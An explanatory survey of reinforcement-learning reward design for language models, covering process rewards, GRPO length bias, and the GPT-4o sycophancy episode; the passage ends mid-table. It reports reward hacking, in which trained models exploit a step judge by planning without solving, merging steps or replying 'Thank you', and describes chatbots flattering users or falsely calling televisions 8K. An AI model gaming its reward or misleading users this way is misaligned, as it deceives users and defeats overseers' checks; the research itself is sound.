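A single wrong step ruins a proof, however good the other steps are. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for steps, so a model can make up for a wrong step by writing more good ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, follows this convention and defines the process reward for a piece of reasoning as the sum of the rewards for its steps. (An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole answer, usually for a correct final result.)

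Suppose a step judge, a model that scores each step of an answer, gives scores between −1 and 1. One answer has three sound steps at 0.9 each. Another has six steps that are true but empty, such as restating the question, at 0.8 each, and then a wrong step at −0.9:

| Aggregation rule | Three sound steps | Six empty steps and a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | −0.9 |

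The sum ranks the wrong answer higher, and each further empty step would add 0.8 to its lead. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process rewards can lead to overly long or unnecessary reasoning. The minimum ranks the two answers correctly, and padding the wrong answer can't change that, because an extra step never raises a minimum. The mean also ranks this pair correctly, but it is less reliable. If the judge gave the sound steps only 0.7, perhaps because they were harder to follow, 17 empty steps would be enough to put the wrong answer ahead.

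### Selecting answers and training on them

Process rewards first proved useful for choosing among finished answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of many solutions as right or wrong, and released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. They compared a judge trained on step labels with judges trained only on whether the final answer was correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the gain from step labels at about 8 percent.

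Such judges worked less well as a reward in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model in 2025 with outcome rewards, and its report lists process reward models among the unsuccessful attempts. A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in selection, because the model can learn to exploit them.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Stop Summation* that developers who select answers with a step judge usually rate each answer by its lowest step score, but add the scores up in training. The paper proposed a method, PURE, that uses the minimum in training too.

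### Training on the worst step

They first trained a judge on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The judge averaged an F1 score of 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. That was slightly above the best result reported with the benchmark, but the judge still made many mistakes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is its own reward plus all later rewards. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step scores and $w$ is the worst step, PURE gives step $t$ the credit

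$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, because it helped lead there. Later steps get nothing, because they no longer affect the minimum. To implement this without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then add as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

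Low scores get large weights, and as $T$ approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the padded answer above has a total of −0.90 instead of 3.9. With $T = 1$, the total is −0.01, a much looser approximation to the minimum.

They illustrate the difference with an answer from training in which the model wrote three steps of planning and six of solution. The last column uses $T = 1$:

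| Step | Judge's score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, sound | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, sound | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

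Training on the summed scores makes the planning more likely and every solving step less likely, including the two sound ones. Training on the weighted scores makes the whole answer less likely, as an outcome reward would, and reduces the likelihood of the first wrong step the most.

### Results on three models

Cheng and colleagues trained three base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with three kinds of reward: a check of the final answer, the step judge alone, and the step judge plus an answer check for a random tenth of the problems. With the sum, training collapsed at the 25th update, even when it included the answer checks. By the 80th update the average score on five benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training was still stable after 200 updates. The runs that used the judge also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark, MATH-500,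 in about 30 percent of the updates that the answer check alone needed. (That saving leaves out the human labour behind PRM800K.)

These are the averages over the five benchmarks, with the minimum wherever the judge was involved:

| Base model | Before training | Answer check | Judge | Judge and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
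| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the judge alone, the paper gives an average of 49.3, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.)

The 53.3 average depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, which has 40 contest problems. This model solved 33 of them, while the models trained with either reward alone each solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the averages for all three kinds of training lie between 45.3 and 46.0. However, the combination also did best on the other two base models, where its advantage doesn't depend on AMC23. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates them somewhat.

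### Three exploits

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited the judge. One was to plan without solving. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, a model wrote seven steps about which identities to apply, the last of which was to add up the results, and never calculated anything. Summing the step scores encourages this by giving early planning steps so much credit. Cheng and colleagues report that using the minimum step score avoids it.

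Another was to write the whole answer as one giant step. The training code splits an answer into steps at double line breaks, so the model controls the unit that the judge scores. In one version of the training, the code subtracted the average step score of other answers once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two answers both have a total of 0.5, an answer with one step ends up at 0.4, while an answer with ten steps ends up at −0.5. The model learned to avoid double line breaks. In one such answer, it gave the length of a triangle's median as √545 when the correct length is 30. The minimum does not cure this, because the minimum of one score is that score. Changing the baseline so that it no longer depended on the number of steps did. (The way a training loss weights long and short answers can cause a similar bias.)

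The last exploit was to write no solution. Models replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the judge gave these replies high scores. It scores each step from the question and the text so far, so it can't detect that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum step score doesn't prevent this either, because it doesn't penalize missing steps. The exploit appeared in every experiment that relied on the judge alone. In one run it began at update 270, when the judge's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

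Answer checks can also fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a combined run, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker marked as correct. The judge didn't detect the repetition because its training data contained no examples of it, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Whether step labels are necessary

If outcome rewards can teach a model as much as step labels, developers have less reason to rely on a fallible judge. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a result for learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Using only each trajectory's total reward, instead of a reward for every step, increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

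The method fits step rewards so that their sums match the recorded totals. One step could be rated too high and another too low without changing the sum. But when many trajectories pass through the same state, the steps before it are followed by many different continuations, and such errors can't cancel in all of them.

This argument is weaker for language models. The state of a language model is all the text so far, so two answers that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that their requirement on the data then means covering whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder.

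The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, under this assumption, learning from outcome labels increases the data needed by a factor of $H$, the number of steps. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step does, learning from outcomes can require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories.

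Suppose a proof has 20 steps with two options at each, one right and one wrong. There are about a million combinations, and only one is a valid proof. If someone labels every step of one attempt, the learner knows the whole proof. If the label is the number of right steps, a few dozen varied attempts are enough to work out the proof. If the label is only "valid" or "invalid", almost every attempt is invalid and rules out only that one combination.

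Language models usually start far from this worst case. A model that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.9, independently, completes 12 percent of its proofs, which gives an outcome reward plenty of successes to reinforce. (For agents that collect their own data, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found problems where outcome rewards need exponentially more data even though the step rewards add up.)

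Jia and colleagues also identify a step score that developers can safely add up, which is the step's advantage relative to a fixed policy. For a proof, this is how much the step changes that policy's chance of finishing correctly. Suppose the chance is 50 percent at the start. Three sound steps that complete the proof raise it to 100 percent, so their advantages add up to 0.5. In an answer with six empty steps and then a fatal error, the chance stays at 50 percent until the error reduces it to 0, so the advantages add up to −0.5. The sum now ranks the two answers correctly, for the same reason that potential-based bonuses are safe.

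So the sum suits scores for progress, while the minimum suits scores for correctness. PRM800K contains labels for correctness.

### Step scores for agents

Agent researchers have continued to use step scores, partly because all attempts at a task often get the same outcome reward, which leaves no difference to learn from. In the first round of training in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), every attempt failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

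Judging an agent's steps also differs from judging a proof. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for correctly judging whole solutions and found that the models got better at locating the first wrong step. The gains were smaller and less consistent for agent tasks, where failure may come from an action the agent never took.

Adding step scores can still work well for agents. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep retraining the judge on the agent's latest successes and failures, and add each step's advantage to the advantage for the whole task. This raised the success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 77.4 to 86.5 percent. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the outcome to the average of several independent judgements of each step.

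Fan and colleagues use a general-purpose model to estimate the probability that each step made progress. Each action gets credit only for its own step's score, relative to the average step score in attempts at the same task, so padding with average steps gains nothing. To test whether the source of the scores matters, they replaced the model with a rule that scored any valid action with a new effect 1 and all other actions 0. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, it succeeded on 11 percent of household tasks with the rule, 37 percent with outcome rewards alone, and 72 percent with the model. Each figure comes from one run.

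The choice of baseline also mattered. An untrained shopping agent mostly buys the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. Comparing every step with the overall average taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

### Credit only for successful attempts

Another remedy is gating, or giving the extra rewards only when the task succeeds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose reward was the sum of a score for correct answers and scores for conduct, such as basing answers on retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. The training reward reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

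Verma then multiplied the conduct scores by a gate that depends on $c$, the correctness of the answer from 0 to 1:

$$R = c + \frac{c}{1+e^{-c}} \times \text{conduct}$$

If good conduct is worth 0.4, a completely wrong answer earns 0.4 under the plain sum and 0 with the gate. A fully correct answer earns 1.4 under the plain sum and 1.29 with the gate. The gate stopped the exploitation. A later run without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so the sum was probably not the only cause of the original failure. The evidence comes from one author's small-scale experiments, and Verma warns that some of the evaluation results conflict.

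Under gating, an agent that never succeeds never gets credit for a good step. Verma recommends always rewarding valid and safe actions, rewarding progress when a program can confirm it, and gating only the rewards for extras such as efficiency. For mathematics, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds step scores to the outcome reward without a gate, so the step scores can still rank the attempts at a problem when all of them fail. *VeriGate* (2026) uses the answer check to control the step scores, on the grounds that a learned judge may be biased or exploitable.

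### The rule or the judge

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum for the collapse. When they replaced it with the minimum and kept the same judge, training collapsed at update 270 instead of update 25. But the change also made the rewards smaller. With step scores from −1 to 1, the sum for a ten-step answer can range from −10 to 10, while the minimum stays between −1 and 1, and large rewards can destabilise training whatever they measure. Testing a mean, or a sum scaled down to the same range, would have helped separate these explanations.

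Fan and colleagues instead kept the rule for combining scores and changed the judge that produced them, and success rose from 11 to 72 percent. Their result shows that a bad judge can ruin training even without the kind of sum PURE describes. Neither study tested two rules with each of two judges, so they can't show whether the rule or the judge matters more.

Even with a perfect judge of correctness, the sum would favour the padded answer in the first example, because its six empty steps are true and would still score highly. Using the minimum step score doesn't solve every problem either. "Thank you" contains no false step, so a perfect judge of single steps could pass it, leaving the minimum high. A final-answer check would catch this in problems that end with a number. A proof has no such number, so a person or a model has to read the whole argument and decide whether it is complete.

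## Spreading one verdict over the tokens of an answer

A program that checks only the final result gives one reward for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, but training adjusts the probability of each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train R1, gives every token in an answer the same credit. The rule for averaging over tokens then determines how much weight each answer gets in the update, and it can also change how long the answers become.

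### One advantage, copied to every token

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the method. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, often 16. A checker gives each answer a reward $R_i$, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, which compares it with the rest of the group:

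$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

The training method copies the advantage $A_i$ to every token in answer $i$, averages over the tokens, and updates the model to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate a separate advantage for each token. GRPO does without this network, but it penalizes the sound opening of a failed proof as much as the mistake that ruined it. Step-level rewards are meant to distinguish the two. GRPO also provides no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers per problem and found that this happened for more than half of the problems in two common datasets.

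The averaging step has two common versions. Let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in answer $i$, and let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the contribution of its token $t$, which is the advantage times a measure of how much more likely the model now makes that token. The original GRPO averages within each answer and then across answers:

$$J_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,T_i}}{T_i}$$

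The alternative is a single average over all the tokens in the group:

$$J_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \left(\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,T_i}\right)}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 200 and 1,000 tokens. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

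| Answer | Token weight, averaging by answer | Answer's share | Token weight, averaging over tokens | Answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1/400 | 25% | 1/1,600 | 6.25% |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 1/1,200 | 25% | 1/1,600 | 18.75% |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 1/800 | 25% | 1/1,600 | 12.5% |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 1/4,000 | 25% | 1/1,600 | 62.5% |

Averaging by answer gives a token in the longest answer a tenth of the weight of one in the shortest, while averaging over tokens gives the wrong answers three quarters of the total weight.

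### Which rule favours long answers

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. From this, Shen and colleagues derive the standard result that an update meant to raise the expected reward should multiply each answer's reward by the sum of its tokens' log-probability gradients, not their mean. A rule that gives every token the same fixed weight does this. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, $T_i$, has the same effect as changing the answer's advantage from $A_i$ to $A_i/T_i$.

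Suppose the model makes a fatal mistake just before token 200. If it stops at 200 tokens, the answer counts as −1/200, or −0.005. If it continues to 1,000 tokens, the answer counts as only −0.001, so training favours continuing. Among correct answers, training favours shorter ones, because a 100-token answer counts as 0.01 and a 300-token answer as only 0.0033. With a fixed weight per token, every wrong answer counts as −1 and every correct one as 1, whatever its length.

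The bias towards long wrong answers therefore comes from averaging within each answer, which divides by its length, rather than from copying one advantage to every token. In the introduction to *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute the bias to spreading credit evenly over tokens, but their derivation also divides by length, and the bias disappears without that division.

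Averaging over tokens has a different weakness, which *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls sign-length coupling. The balance between encouraging correct answers and discouraging wrong ones depends on their average lengths, which are 200 and 600 tokens in the example. Over many groups, the updates still point roughly towards higher expected reward, with no preference for either length. But each update is a noisy estimate from a few answers, and in the example a single failure supplies 62.5 percent of it. That could make training less stable, particularly because lowering the probability of one text does not determine what the model will write instead.

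### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Two groups proposed repairs in March 2025. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by length. In their experiments, this kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. They also found that popular open-source versions of PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives, divided by length even though PPO's published formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because texts are packed into blocks of equal length.

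Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all the answers to a question are correct or nearly all are wrong. Verma describes the resulting bias as giving very easy and very hard questions larger advantages than evenly balanced ones, but this is true only of the rare answers to those questions. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, but the other 15 have advantages of −0.26, and the average absolute advantage is 0.48. For a question with eight correct answers, the average is 1. Without the division, the two averages would be 0.12 and 0.5. The division therefore raises the hard question's average only from 23 to 48 percent of the balanced question's.

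The other repair came from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that averages over tokens. Its developers argued that averaging by answer teaches too little from good long answers and punishes long, repetitive gibberish too lightly. They started from GRPO and added their changes one at a time, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 30 to 50. Averaging over tokens added one point, from 41 to 42, and leaving out groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong added the last eight. The order of the additions may have affected these figures. The developers valued averaging over tokens mainly because it made training more stable.

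### One probability ratio per answer

Developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers, so the model being trained soon differs from the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio so that, for example, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2. Shen and colleagues call the combination of token-level ratios and an answer-level advantage a granularity mismatch.

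*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which gives each answer $y_i$ a single ratio:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

The exponent makes answers of different lengths comparable. If every token becomes 1 percent more likely, the ratio without the exponent is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens, but $s_i$ is 1.01 for both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the idea as matching the unit of the correction to the unit of the reward.

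GSPO applies clipping to the whole answer. Suppose that one token in a correct 100-token answer doubles in probability and the others stay the same. GRPO clips that token and keeps learning from the other 99. In GSPO, the ratio $s_i$ is 1.007, which exceeds the upper limit of 1.0025 that Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, so the entire answer stops contributing. In a 1,000-token answer, the same change gives a ratio of only 1.0007, and the entire answer still contributes.

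GSPO's benefit may come from its answer-level clipping rather than from the matched ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment on a 30-billion-parameter model that kept the clipping but removed the ratios as weights. The learning curves with and without the ratios mostly overlapped.

GSPO also keeps the length bias. Its gradient, which *HISPO* (2026) writes out, still divides each answer's contribution by $T_i$. (*HISPO* proposes segments as a unit between the token and the answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, propose sentences, arguing that when people have judged only whole replies, dividing the credit too finely can amplify noise.)

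Liu, Yin and colleagues remove the division by multiplying each answer's loss by its length, a method they call LUSPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.3 with GSPO to 41.3, and the average answer grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens. On six benchmarks that combine images and text, LUSPO averaged 45.6, compared with 44.0 for GRPO and 43.6 for GSPO. GRPO beat LUSPO on two of the six, including DynaMath, where LUSPO came last.

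Removing the division by length made answers longer in this study, whereas Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from getting longer. Both results fit the derivation, because dividing by length favours short correct answers as well as long wrong ones. The net effect on length depends on which answers dominate the updates. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that correct answers dominate in GSPO because its clipping, as developers usually set it, discards more of the wrong ones. In their image-and-text experiment, GSPO's answers did become steadily shorter. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made the answers longer instead, so length depends on both the loss and the training data.

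### Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues tried to avoid the weaknesses of both averages. Their method, Balanced Aggregation, averages over the tokens of the correct answers and over the tokens of the wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct,

$$J_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{k}{G}\,\text{mean}_{\text{correct tokens}}(\ell) + \frac{G-k}{G}\,\text{mean}_{\text{wrong tokens}}(\ell)$$

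In the example, each set gets half the weight. A token in either correct answer has a weight of 1/800, and a token in either wrong answer has a weight of 1/2,400.

This restores the balance between correct and wrong answers but brings back some of the length bias, because a longer wrong answer lowers the weight of every wrong token. The table shows what each rule does to the tokens of the longest answer, depending on whether it stops at 200 tokens or continues to 1,000:

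| Averaging rule | Token weight if it stops at 200 | Token weight if it continues to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| By answer | 1/800 | 1/4,000 |
| Balanced | 1/800 | 1/2,400 |
| Over the group's tokens | 1/800 | 1/1,600 |
| Fixed weight, as in Dr. GRPO | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Averaging over the group's tokens also has a little of the bias, because an answer's own length is part of the total, but the bias shrinks as groups get larger. With Balanced Aggregation, it depends instead on the number of wrong answers in the group. If there is only one, its tokens get exactly the weight they would get from averaging by answer.

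Huang and colleagues compared the three averages by training two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on each of two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They used 16 answers per question and 500 training steps, and kept everything except the averaging rule the same. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks of mathematics and coding, first at the best point in training and then at the end:

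| Model and training data | By answer | Over tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

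They also measured how many problems each model solved at least once in eight attempts, which makes 16 comparisons in all. Balanced Aggregation was best in ten, averaging over tokens in three (all with Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Polaris), and averaging by answer in the other three. At the end of training on Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B solved fewer problems at least once with Balanced Aggregation than with either alternative.

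Most of Balanced Aggregation's advantage appears late in training. Averaged over the four settings, its best accuracy is 42.2, compared with 42.1 for averaging over tokens and 41.9 for averaging by answer. The final accuracies are 40.2, 38.4 and 39.3, respectively. A developer who keeps the best version from each run would therefore gain little from Balanced Aggregation. The results include no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

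Averaging over tokens generally did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and averaging by answer generally did better on Qwen3-1.7B. Huang and colleagues attribute this to answer lengths. Answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied more in length, which makes equal weight per answer more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap between the lengths of correct and wrong answers, which makes sign-length coupling worse. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two models and there are exceptions. For instance, averaging by answer gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B higher final accuracy when it was trained on DAPO-17k.

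Their other evidence of harm is that the training loss of Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted far above zero with averaging over tokens. But this follows from how the loss is calculated. Before the first update on a batch, all the probability ratios are 1, so the loss in the four-answer example is $(1{,}200 - 400)/1{,}600 = 0.5$. With either of the other rules it is 0. A high loss therefore means that wrong answers are longer than correct ones, not that the model is learning badly. Averaging over tokens also did comparatively well on this model.

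### Longer answers and better reasoning

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, its answers grew steadily longer. Many researchers thought the model was learning to reflect and check its work, but the length bias could also explain the growth. One way to test this is to look at correct and wrong answers separately, as Samineni and colleagues did for a small model trained with GRPO on Countdown, a number puzzle. The correct answers stayed about the same length, and the growth came mainly from the wrong ones.

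Averaging by answer should produce that result, but the mix of puzzles the model got wrong also changed. As the model improved, more of its remaining failures probably came from hard puzzles, which may lead to longer attempts under any loss. Following the same puzzles throughout training would help separate the two explanations.

Liu, Chen and colleagues add two reasons for doubt. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers with such self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

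The averaging rule does not fully explain answer length. Mu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. The model trained on wrong answers relied more on long answers. When they capped answers at 8,192 tokens, its AIME 2024 score fell by 5.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the model trained on correct answers. When they repeated the training with Dr. GRPO's correction, the scores fell by 4.9 and 3.7 points. The correction changed none of the scores they compared by more than 1.8 points, so most of the difference between the two models must have had another cause.

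Longer reasoning can also be useful up to a point. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three models with different limits on length. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length, reached a peak, and then levelled off or fell. The best version of Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024 scored 24.7 percent with answers of about 6,600 tokens. The version trained by averaging over tokens, without a length penalty, wrote over 12,000 tokens per answer and scored 19.5 percent. With Qwen3-1.7B, though, training without a penalty worked as well as the best penalty or slightly better.

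Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. As answers got longer, the most common one was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. The two measures diverged because longer answers to the same problem disagreed with each other more often. A developer who takes a vote among many answers may therefore want longer reasoning than one who shows each user a single answer.

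## Rating single ChatGPT replies before their effects are known

A program can grade a mathematical answer as soon as it is written, because later events do not change whether it is correct. But the value of advice about a job offer or a family quarrel depends on what the user does next, and developers usually collect the user's rating before then. This rating of a single reply is therefore a proxy for an effect on the user that may take weeks to appear.

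OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

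Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the merits, and it released the new version.

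The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

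### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer account, three days later, was more cautious. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made this worse.

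OpenAI therefore established what it had changed, what its tests had shown and how the released model behaved, but it inferred the cause of that behavior. Training the same model with and without the thumbs signal would test the inference, but neither account mentions such a test. (A separate fault is that the signal pools ratings from people who want different things.) Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

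A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, supports the inference but complicates it. The teams that examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but four employees said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. A measure that covered several days therefore also favoured the sycophantic version, and a longer window would not have been enough to catch the problem. OpenAI went back to a version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic.

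### A rating as a forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why immediate ratings can mislead even when users answer honestly. Let $U$ be how well things turn out for the user after reply $y$. A rating given on the spot measures the user's forecast, while the target is the real average:

$$F(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user's beliefs after } y}[U], \qquad V(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{world}}[U \mid \text{user acts after } y]$$

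A reply can change $V$ only through what the user does, but it can change $F$ through what the user expects as well. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making the user too optimistic.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and a certain set has a 20 percent chance of being one. A suitable set is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0:

| Reply | Shopper's belief that it is 8K | Decision | Forecast when rating | Real average |
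|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The maker doesn't say, but probably not" | 20% | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it's 8K" | 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Collecting more ratings would only confirm that shoppers prefer the false reply. Asking the same shoppers after delivery would reverse the order.

Liang and colleagues therefore delay the rating until the evaluator knows something about the outcome. Real outcomes take time, and letting bad advice harm people would be unethical, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate what happens next.

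### Simulated shoppers and real ones

The experiments covered an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The chatbot sees a table with the prices and eight features of three options, and the user has to ask about them. A larger language model plays the user and picks one option or none. It also compares two consultations, in one condition right after the decision and in the other after learning more about the outcome, such as whether the purchase meets the user's requirement.

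The chatbot's true utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. These are results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, Llama-2-7B, in the shop, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new replies during training:

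| Feedback and training method | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated users bought something unsuitable. Those users would have done better to buy nothing. In one consultation, the chatbot wrongly described two televisions as having 8K resolution. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the other two settings.

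The simulation doesn't need to be very accurate. PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model, rather than the larger one, simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues say this is because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its answers.

They then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

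| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regretted the decision |
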